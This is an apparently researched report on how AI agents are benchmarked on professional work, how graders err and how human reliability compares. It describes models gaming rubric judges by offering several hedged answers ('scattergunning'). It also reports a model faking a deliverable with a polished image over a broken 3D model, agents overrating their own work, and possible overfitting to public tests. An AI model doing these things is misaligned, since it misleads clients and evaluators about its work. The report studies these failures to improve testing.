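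When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, slightly below the 16% reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In the 10 November ranking, reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

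Some of the rise between launch and July came from better conditions. The original limit was $30 of computing per project. By July it was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent to act as a demanding client, sending work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center found that agents overrated their own work and that the second agent's criticism helped. A customer using an ordinary chat window has none of these advantages and can expect worse results.

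Better testing conditions are a less likely explanation for the latest jump. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% in the November ranking, and its successor scored 41.3%. If the testers ran both models the same way, most of that difference comes from the model.

Two examples from July show how models can fail. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs were crude. Another project needed a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, and a client who looked only at that might have paid for the work, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

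The 41.3% figure is not the share of all remote work that Fable 5.2 can do, because the index leaves out any work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service. Many freelancers also ask the client which of two readings of a brief is right. A model taking the test can't ask, but it doesn't need to, because the test includes only projects whose files were complete.

### Tests written to be difficult

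Kan and colleagues published their own test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis built it with 14 companies that specialise in data for particular fields. It covers eleven areas where SemiAnalysis expects AI to earn the most money, including chip design, quantitative trading, biology, law and software engineering. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

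Kan and colleagues wanted a test at the limit of what models can do, and they discuss how much expertise it takes to write a task that the leading models solve less than 20% of the time. The top score of 12% shows that they succeeded. The test may be very good for ranking models, but its average score reflects how they chose the tasks, so it would be a mistake to conclude that models fail at 88% of valuable work.

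Safety filters also lower some of the scores. The filters on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes block requests about hacking, biology or AI alignment, and a blocked task scores zero. Someone who needs the work done can reasonably count this as a failure, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the skill.

The first version of APEX-Agents had a milder form of the same selection. Its task writers could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then revise the drafts. In January, all three models scored about 18%, several points below GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Tuning the tasks to make those three models fail would likely produce such a gap, although GPT-5.2 was also newer than GPT-5. The Remote Labor Index is less open to this objection because its makers started from 550 finished projects and kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality.

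### New tasks for old tests

A test can also become too easy once its tasks are public, because they may end up in training data and developers may tune their models on similar tasks. Mercor checks for this by having experts write new tasks in the style of a public test.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer, and automated tests check the results. Mercor added 99 jobs. Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the original jobs and 47.5% on the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.4% and 45.8%, and Grok 4.6 scored 84.6% and 45.5%. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 had the best score on the new jobs, 54.0%.

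The new jobs may just be harder, so these falls don't prove that the models had practised on the old ones. All three models' scores fell by similar amounts, between 36 and 40 points, as they would if the new jobs were harder. Mercor's additions don't always match the originals in difficulty. On its extension of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 70.7% on the new questions and 44.9% on the originals. Mercor also sells expert-written tasks to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the public ones are no longer useful.

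The evidence of overfitting is stronger when models' scores fall by very different amounts on the same new tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 82.9% on the old public tasks and 82.7% on Mercor's new ones, while Claude Fable 5 fell from 95.9% to 78.7%. If the new tasks were merely harder, DeepSeek's score should have dropped too. Fable 5's thirteen-point lead on the public tasks apparently did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

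Scores fell less on GDPval. On 132 new tasks, Opus 5.5 dropped from 88.3% to 75.8%, Gemini 4 Argon from 85.9% to 76.4%, and Fable 5.1 from 86.6% to 68.7%. Whatever caused the drops, the lower scores are a better guide to what a customer will get, because the customer's own task will also be new to the model.

### Delegated work inside OpenAI

All of these tests use tasks chosen for testing, but OpenAI has also published figures on work that its researchers actually gave to agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July, but that agents still needed a lot of steering. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

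OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that in October, agents working on their own succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%.

Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which means watching a long computation for problems, but only 35% at launching such runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Rates varied less across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

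These figures are useful because the tasks were real and the people who set them wanted the results, but they have weaknesses that a test with fixed tasks avoids. An AI agent, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, judged whether each task in the September report had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those out could bias the success rate in either direction. If researchers tend to abandon failing tasks without comment, many failures will be among the uncertain cases and the published rate will be too high. It will be too low if they comment only when dissatisfied, because many successes will then be left out. The task lengths are also estimates.

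The choice of tasks is a bigger problem when comparing March with October. According to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will send them more of it, which raises the rate even if the agents stay the same. But people also attempt harder tasks as their tools improve, which would hide some of the progress. The September report found that they delegated longer and higher-level work over time.

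Some of the failures may not be the agent's fault, since a researcher can ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and a tool can break. Naam allows for these cases in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and still calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The figure is about nine minutes for similar data from Google. Both numbers depend on debatable adjustments and estimates. Still, 80% is a modest standard for delegated work, and OpenAI's unadjusted success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is well below it.

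People outside OpenAI may get better or worse results. They may do worse because OpenAI's researchers know the models unusually well and use them heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. They may do better because much office work is neither difficult nor peculiar, unlike research code at an AI company.

### Why the same model scores 86% and 17%

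The table gives Gemini 4 Argon's scores on the November leaderboards. This model was tested on many of these benchmarks, and using a single model keeps differences between models from affecting the comparison across tests.

| Test | What the model has to produce | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and slides from a full brief | Mean score | 85.9% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Usually a written answer, from information in about 167 files | Pass@1 or mean score | 82.4% |
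| APEX-Accounting | Reconciliations, financial statements, audit papers | Pass@1 or mean score | 71.5% |
| τ³-Banking | A correctly handled request from a simulated bank customer | Pass@1 | 58.1% |
| Harvey LAB | Legal memos, contracts and court filings | Pass@1 | 27.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | A finished freelance project | Share a client would accept | 17.1% |

Differences in how strictly the tasks are scored probably explain much of this. The three highest scores are the ones that may include partial credit, while the three lowest count only complete success. The number of criteria also matters. A long legal memo can go wrong in many more places than a price-earnings ratio calculation. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete about 81% of tasks with four criteria but only 36% of tasks with twenty. In practice, mistakes tend to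 occur together, so the drop is less steep.

Argon does not draft contracts dependably, though someone who saw only the APEX-Agents leaderboard might expect it to. Law makes up a third of APEX-Agents 1.1, but Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* shows that only 10 of the 80 law tasks require a file. In Harvey LAB, which the legal software company Harvey built with attorneys, all 1,749 tasks end in a work product such as a memo or a marked-up contract. Argon scored 27.4% on Harvey LAB, the highest of any model.

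The type of file makes surprisingly little difference when the work is otherwise similar. In January, the three best models on APEX-Agents scored five to seven points lower on tasks that required a document, spreadsheet or presentation than on tasks that required a message. File type matters more when models handle the format badly. Much of the Remote Labor Index consists of video, 3D models and building plans, which require a model to operate specialised software and check the result by eye. Models' early successes on the index were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data. Projects with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as several views of the same house, remain among the hardest.

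How long a task takes a person is a reasonable guide to its difficulty for models within one kind of work, but a poor one across different kinds. A typical Remote Labor Index project takes a person several times as long as an APEX-Agents task, but this probably doesn't explain the index's low scores. The Center for AI Safety found that success within the index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. The models tested in July could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. OpenAI's success rates do fall as tasks get longer, from 46% to 35%, but its tasks are all AI research and so are more alike.

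The effect of the amount of *context* is less obvious. GDPval's briefs and the freelance briefs are all complete, yet scores on the two are far apart. A complete brief removes one cause of failure, but the model may still be unable to build what the brief describes. On APEX-Agents, much of the task is finding the context, and the large benefit of searching suggests that runs often fail at that step, before the model needs any financial or legal skill.

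Almost all of these scores are averages over single attempts, so they overstate the share of tasks a model can complete on every attempt. The leaderboards also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November. It may well raise the best scores, as Fable 5.2 did on the Remote Labor Index days earlier.

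## Can the grading of open-ended work be trusted?

Two good lawyers can draft quite different contracts from the same instructions, so a contract can't be marked against an answer key, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Testers mostly do this in one of four ways. They ask experts to compare the work with a professional's, check it against a list of criteria, ask whether a client would accept it, or, for code, ask whether the software's maintainers would merge it into the official version. The same piece of work can pass under one method and fail under another.

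### Blind comparison with a professional

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), experts took over an hour on average to make each blind comparison. These comparisons give credit for qualities that are hard to put in a checklist, such as a clear structure or a slide that looks right. But each preference combines different strengths into one judgment. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so someone who only needs the numbers to be right can't tell from a win rate which model to use.

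Blind comparison also has no minimum standard, so two useless reports can tie and a usable report can lose to a better one. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the experts rated its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% for catastrophic mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they preferred GPT-5's work after all. In the rest, nearly half, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A manager who wants something usable would therefore have counted far fewer failures than the original experts did.

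The 23% also show how much experts disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Experts' average agreement was 70.8%. Two graders who each tossed a coin to choose between a win and a loss would average 50%.

To interpret the 71% figure, suppose that every comparison has a right answer, with no ties, and that each expert independently finds it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 71% when q is about 82%. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. In reality, some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, and adding graders doesn't produce a right answer when there isn't one.

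Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so grading gets harder as models improve. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Expert time is expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI grader, which agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with one another. However, the grader used GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons, and one matched human experts on 23 of 32. With so few comparisons, its true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. The judges' agreement with one another is also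 weak evidence that they are accurate, because similar models may overlook the same faults.

### Rubrics and scattergunning

A rubric replaces one large judgment with several small ones, such as whether a memo gives the correct price-earnings ratio. This makes it much clearer why a piece of work failed. But if the work must meet every criterion, a trivial omission counts as much as a disastrous one. Also, nobody can list in advance everything that matters. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects and gave them up. Work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

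Rubrics can also reward length, since a longer answer is more likely to include what a criterion requires. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of replies to clinicians, corrects for this. According to Mercor, a reply loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, so a 6,000-character reply loses nearly 12 points.

In early July 2026, Bennett and colleagues discovered a more serious version of this problem on APEX-Agents, a form of hedging they call *scattergunning*. A model that offered one figure based on the median and another based on the mean could get credit if either was right. A banker who handed in both would leave the client to make a choice the banker was paid to make.

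Hedging is sometimes the right response because a request may leave out something essential. Penalising hedging was therefore not enough, and Bennett and colleagues also had to repair the tasks, which took three rounds of audits with professionals.

The penalty required a new AI judge. Bennett and colleagues labelled 1,407 verdicts on individual criteria by hand, used most of them to refine the judge's instructions, and kept 354 for testing. The new judge caught far more scattergunning than the old one and was more accurate than the average of three human graders, but it also wrongly failed 8.0% of good answers, compared with 5.3% for the old judge. Some older models lost more than 20% of their pass@1 under the new judge, despite the warning in their instructions, while the newest models generally lost nothing.

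The problem may not be solved everywhere yet. According to Mercor's list of methods, AI judges apply expert-written rubrics in most of its tests of professional work, and a habit that a model learns from one rubric may well raise its scores on others.

### What a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses an overall judgment of whether a reasonable client would accept the work. This catches faults such as an advertisement that stops too early, even if the work would meet many individual criteria.

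The evaluators know which work is the freelancer's, so their opinions about AI could affect their verdicts. They also take only 11.4 minutes on average, while a GDPval expert took 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. Eleven minutes is probably enough to notice a misshapen bathroom, but an evaluator could easily miss a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet. The evaluators also compare the work with a freelancer's version, which a real client usually doesn't have. Some work that a client would happily pay for will therefore fail because a freelancer did it better.

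Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a project, compared with 71% agreement on GDPval. The higher figure is little evidence that evaluators can recognise good work, because the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who ignored the work and each accepted a random 3% of it would agree about as often. The evaluators' comparisons between two AI agents are more informative. They could prefer either agent or call a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They made opposite choices only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as the work improves, and suggest countering this with more experienced evaluators and more time.

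The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this judgment. It built an AI judge that opens both sets of files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the model's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of work by four earlier models, in line with the human verdicts. Then it applied the same judge to newer models:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
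|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer see whether a new version is better than the last. But a developer couldn't use it to measure how often the work is acceptable.

This is probably because the judge has the same weaknesses as the models it grades. To catch GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture, for instance, a judge has to open the 3D model behind it. The Center does not report how its judge graded this project, but argues that an AI that can't reliably operate 3D software won't inspect the geometry.

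### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can at least test code by running it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how often maintainers would accept code that passes its tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers.

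The adjustment is necessary because maintainers are inconsistent too. METR also gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

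Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, but in others the change broke something else or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had missed real bugs as well as ugly code. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting and other elicitation could probably fix many of the problems, so its result doesn't measure the best the models can do. An earlier METR study made a similar comparison on just 18 tasks with one model, with METR's own researchers as the reviewers. Those tasks were much larger, averaging over 500 changed lines against about 17, so the two studies' results aren't comparable.

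Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, and these tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this on only one of 27 issues, but people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to grade work by the maintainers' standard. They work with Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and a run that fails any of them scores zero.

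In one task, the model had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. A user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

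Lu and colleagues also had the author of each task test its rubric by acting as a lazy programmer and trying to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author then wrote a valid solution unlike the official one to check that it passed. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false-positive rate is 81% lower than that of an older test, SWE-Bench Pro. People who write rubrics for law or finance could use the same method. A rubric author who had tried to cheat on APEX-Agents might well have thought of giving two answers.

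Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter criteria and larger tasks than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on this one, and Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. These scores aren't the share of runs that a maintainer would merge, because a run that clears every blocker can still lose points for minor faults. The share of runs that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score. Automated tests and a language model apply the criteria, without a maintainer reviewing each run, so the score is a prediction of what maintainers would decide. A check like METR's would show how accurate that prediction is.

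### What grading errors do to reliability scores

Suppose an agent does good work every time, but the grader wrongly fails 5% of it at random. The agent's pass@1 will be 95%, but its pass^8 will be 0.95^8, or about 66%. A reader would conclude that the agent sometimes fails on about a third of the tasks, even though all of those failures are grading errors.

A faulty rubric marks correct work as failed on the same task in every run. If 5% of tasks have such a rubric, an agent that always succeeds will score 95% on both pass@1 and pass^8. Random grading errors make an agent look inconsistent, while errors that recur on the same tasks make it look unable to do them. Errors in the agent's favour distort best-case scores more. If a grader passes 5% of bad work at random, an agent that never succeeds will have a pass@8 of 34%.

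Using several graders helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. This table gives the measured pass^8 of a perfect agent:

| Good work that each grader wrongly fails | One grader | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 66% | 94% |
| 10% | 43% | 80% |

Asking the same AI judge three times is unlikely to help this much, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

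The effect of a judge's errors depends on how they are distributed. If the new APEX-Agents judge wrongly failed a random 8% of good answers on each criterion, a perfect agent would pass a task with four criteria only 72% of the time, and would pass four runs in a row only 26% of the time. Yet GPT-6 Astra passed all four runs on 56.3% of tasks. So the judge's errors must be rarer on the full test than on the hand-labelled answers, or they must fall repeatedly on the same criteria. Either way, the published figures are not enough to work out how much of the remaining inconsistency is Astra's rather than the judge's.

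A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct an average score. If the grader wrongly fails a share a of good work and wrongly passes a share b of bad work, then:

true success rate = (measured rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good work and wrongly passes 10% of bad work, a measured success rate of 80% means a true rate of about 82%. But these error rates can change from one model to the next. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while human evaluators accepted 15. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15 of those, it wrongly passed 28 of the other 225, or 12%. For earlier models that figure can't have been much above 3%, so a correction based on them would have greatly overstated GPT-5.5's true success rate.

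Testers can also measure a grader's randomness directly by submitting the same file twice. If the verdict changes, the agent can't be the cause.

### A protocol for testing professional work

A test of whether a model does professional work dependably for people who simply ask could run as follows.

1. Draw the tasks at random from work that an organisation has recently finished. Leave out only those that nobody could grade fairly, and publish the reasons. Choosing tasks because models fail them, or because they come with tidy files, would make the success rate meaningless for anyone else.

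2. For each task, ask three people who would ordinarily delegate it to write the request, in the few sentences they would send to a colleague. They should be ordinary users, not prompting specialists, and they should write separately, before seeing any model's attempt. If one person's requests succeed much more often than another's, the model still depends on careful prompting.

3. Fix the model, the harness and any general instructions before their developers see the test tasks. Developers can tune all of these on separate practice tasks. If they change something after seeing a failure, the test needs new tasks.

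4. Run each request four times from a clean start, on different days so that a single outage can't affect every run. Fifty tasks with three requests each then produce 600 pieces of work. Report pass@1 and pass^4 for each request, and the spread between requests.

5. Give professionals who have not seen the tasks the same requests, files, tools and deadlines. Several people should do each task, because someone repeating a task will remember the first attempt. If they may ask the requester a question, the model may too.

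6. Mix the human and AI work together and have two experts grade each piece without knowing its source, with a third to settle disagreements. Their main question is whether they would accept the work as it stands. Before anyone sees the results, the requester should list the faults that would make it unusable, including several answers where the request called for one. Experts should also guess who produced each piece, because if they guess well, the grading isn't really blind. Slip in some duplicates to measure the graders' own inconsistency.

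7. Have the experts rate every failure as usable but weak, unusable, or harmful. An empty file is annoying, but a plausible contract with the wrong liability limit could cost far more, and a success rate counts them equally.

8. Record the minutes people spend writing requests, answering questions, checking results and repairing them. A model that succeeds 90% of the time may save very little if finding the other 10% takes as long as doing the work.

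Grading would be the main expense. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a review took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. At that rate, two reviews of each of the 600 AI pieces would take about 2,180 hours and cost about $103,000, not counting reviews of the human work. An AI judge could do some of the grading, provided experts had first checked its verdicts on work by the same model.

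## How reliable are people at the same work?

Calling a model unreliable usually implies a comparison with a person who would have done the job properly. But testers have measured people's reliability much less carefully than models'. Existing studies suggest that individual professionals fail quite often, and that much of what looks like personal reliability comes from the colleagues and procedures around them.

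"Human level" is also ambiguous. Suppose each accountant in a firm has a 60% chance of reconciling a difficult set of accounts correctly. If a colleague checks the work and repairs 60% of the failures, the success rate rises to 84%. If five accountants work independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, which is the human equivalent of pass@5. An average member of the public might almost never succeed. A model that succeeds 75% of the time is more reliable than an accountant working alone but less reliable than one whose work is checked by a colleague. The firm's clients normally get checked work, but tests of AI are least likely to measure that level of human reliability.

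### What people score on tests built for models

Some of the best data on professionals come from METR, which measured how long software tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports 558 timed attempts at tasks that took from about a minute to 30 hours. The professionals worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, had about five years' experience on average, and had mostly attended leading universities. They succeeded in 286 attempts, or 51%. On a separate set of tasks lasting 30 seconds or less, they succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%.

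The 51% figure probably understates people's competence. People working on contract may give up on someone else's problem sooner than on their own, and some pass marks were high. For seven research tasks, METR set the models' pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so many of those people must have scored below it.

METR estimates how long a task takes people using only successful attempts, so a "two-hour task" is one that typically took two hours for the people who completed it. METR uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate. If half of all attempts at a two-hour task succeed, and half of those successes take less than two hours, a professional given exactly two hours would succeed in only about a quarter of attempts.

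The comparison also depends on which professionals METR timed. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. So a model that matches a skilled newcomer may still be a poor substitute for an employee who knows the system.

Other tests used people with less relevant experience. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Its human testers were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not used the software before. They completed 72% of the tasks, although the median task took them under two minutes. The same kind of testers completed 88% of a sample from WebArena, a test that uses only websites. An office worker who uses the software every day would presumably beat 72%, so a model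 that scores above 72% has outperformed capable beginners but may not match experienced users.

People scored 92% on *GAIA* (2023), a set of 466 questions for AI assistants. A typical question asks how much a restaurant chain earned from food, excluding drinks, according to an attached spreadsheet. After someone wrote a question, two other paid annotators answered it independently. If all three agreed, the question stayed, and if they disagreed, the makers repaired or removed it. About 68% of questions survived unchanged. The 92% comes from this validation work. Removing ambiguous questions is good practice, but it also removes a common reason why people fail, and ordinary requests from a manager rarely get such a check.

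The highest human figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which the ARC Prize Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the benchmark's environments, which are small puzzle games without instructions. The Foundation tested 486 members of the public, had ten people try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Eight out of ten people could fail a game that counts as solvable, although many games had at least six solvers. A game that each person had only a 20% chance of solving would still have a 62% chance of being kept. The 100% figure shows that at least some people can solve each game, but not how often an average person would.

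The testers had reason to try hard, since they received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The Foundation excluded people who skipped quickly through the games, because it thought they had misunderstood the incentive. Excluding them is sensible when checking whether a game is solvable, but it would bias an estimate of how reliably people do paid work.

The test scores models by comparing the number of moves they use with a human baseline. For each level, the Foundation sets the baseline at roughly the median number of moves, counting only people who completed the level. The score is the square of the ratio of baseline moves to the player's moves, so a player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for that level. Many of the people used to set the baseline would score well below 100%.

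The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure a human success rate. Scale Labs describes the freelancers' files as professionally accepted work. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of them as samples of past work from freelancers who had completed 89 jobs on average, and freelancers are unlikely to choose failed jobs as samples to sell. The same freelancers also supplied the briefs and input files, so they already knew what a successful result looked like. The human success rate is therefore 100% by construction. Measuring the real rate would require giving the same briefs to other freelancers and counting late, abandoned and rejected work as failures.

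People generally got one attempt at each task in these tests, so the results don't show how consistent each person is. If professionals succeed on 51% of attempts, perhaps about half of them can always do the task, or perhaps each of them can do it about half the time. A customer can solve the problem by hiring the right person only in the first case.

### Slips in ordinary work

Panko (2016) reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that people make mistakes in about 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing a line of code or doing a calculation. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. In four large collections of industrial software inspections, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code.

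Even low error rates like these compound when one calculation depends on another. If each cell has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. Long legal memos are hard for models for the same reason.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem, because the participants worked alone on artificial tasks that didn't affect their jobs. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether the results apply to real work, and notes that nobody had observed spreadsheet developers in the field closely enough to see them making errors. Audits of finished spreadsheets partly answer this objection. Panko combines the results of 85 intensive inspections, which found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Two of the studies also measured per-cell error rates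 of 1.2% to 2.5%, below the laboratory average but in the expected range. However, most of these were commercial audits, and companies may be more likely to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet that worries them. An error also doesn't have to be large enough to change a decision to be counted.

Safety engineers use similar numbers in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely a worker is to get a particular step wrong. A guide from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets out one such method. The analyst decides whether the step involves diagnosis, action or both, then rates the conditions that affect performance and adjusts the error probability for them. Finally, the analyst allows for dependence between errors and applies a minimum value to the result.

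Panko cites an older handbook by Swain and Guttmann that gives multipliers for different conditions. "New" means less than six months in the job, and "dynamic" tasks need diagnosis and decisions instead of a fixed procedure.

| Stress | Fixed procedure, experienced | Fixed procedure, new | Dynamic task, experienced | Dynamic task, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 |
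| Moderately high | ×2 | ×4 | ×5 | ×10 |

If a worker would normally get a step wrong 2% of the time, a new employee diagnosing a problem under moderately high stress would get it wrong about 20% of the time. The normal rate assumes that the worker is reasonably alert and not under much pressure, but a fair amount of professional work is done late at night before a deadline.

People are also sensitive to the wording of a request. In one of Panko's experiments, the instructions for costing a wall mentioned crews of two working three eight-hour days, and many participants forgot to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours. Omissions made up 53% of errors, compared with 31% in an experiment with a different task, which Panko attributes to the wording. Setting out the labour calculation line by line for the participants would have been a form of focused prompting.

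### How organisations catch mistakes

People usually notice and fix their own errors when the result looks wrong, such as a negative number of employees. But Panko argues that people are aware of very few of the errors they make and remember the ones they caught, so they overestimate their own accuracy. This may partly explain the belief that a competent person simply gets things right.

People miss many errors even when they are deliberately looking for them. Across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people found an average of 60% of the errors in spreadsheets. A single inspector reading code finds only 20% to 40% of the errors. In one study, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Nobody found all 14, and each of the seven harder errors was found by fewer than 40% of the developers.

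Several checkers can do much better than one, even if none is especially good, provided they overlook different things. For example, the result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing an error. If one reviewer finds and correctly fixes 60% of errors, that chance falls to about a third. With two such reviewers working independently it falls to 14%, and with three it falls to 6%.

Reviewers aren't fully independent, because they have similar training and may trust the same plausible number. A 2008 Society of Actuaries article reports Panko's finding that groups of four improved the detection rate by two-thirds, while pairs did not improve it significantly. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors should catch 84% between them. The pairs may have missed the same errors, or the study may have been too small to show a gain. The NRC method allows for this kind of dependence.

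Asking questions prevents errors that review might miss. An employee who isn't sure whether a quoted wage covers one worker or the whole crew can find out in a minute. A reviewer who sees only the finished total may never suspect a misunderstanding, and Panko notes that people are especially bad at detecting omissions. But asking helps only people who realise they are unsure, and the participants who forgot the size of the crew didn't.

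Individuals learn from their mistakes only to a limited extent. According to Panko, error rates stop falling appreciably after about six months in a job, and inexperienced people make at most about twice as many errors as experienced ones. Experience does improve other things, including speed. A firm can reduce errors further by changing its procedures. If an estimate goes out without the crew size, for example, the firm can add a labelled box for it to the template, so that new employees benefit from the lesson without having made the mistake themselves.

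High human reliability therefore depends on something like a harness, with templates, reviewers and people to ask. A model working alone from a two-line request has none of these. If it does worse than a firm, some of the difference comes from the firm's procedures, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

### Errors an organisation can plan for

Humans and models make more of the same mistakes than people tend to assume. Both leave out requirements, misread ambiguous requests and overestimate the quality of their own work. The differences that matter most to a manager are in where they make their mistakes.

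A manager has some familiar ways to predict when people will make mistakes. New staff make more mistakes than experienced staff, and everyone makes more under pressure. Someone who can do the hard part of a job can usually do the easy part too. This last rule often fails with models, as the uneven results on the Remote Labor Index showed. A good result on one job is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will do on the next.

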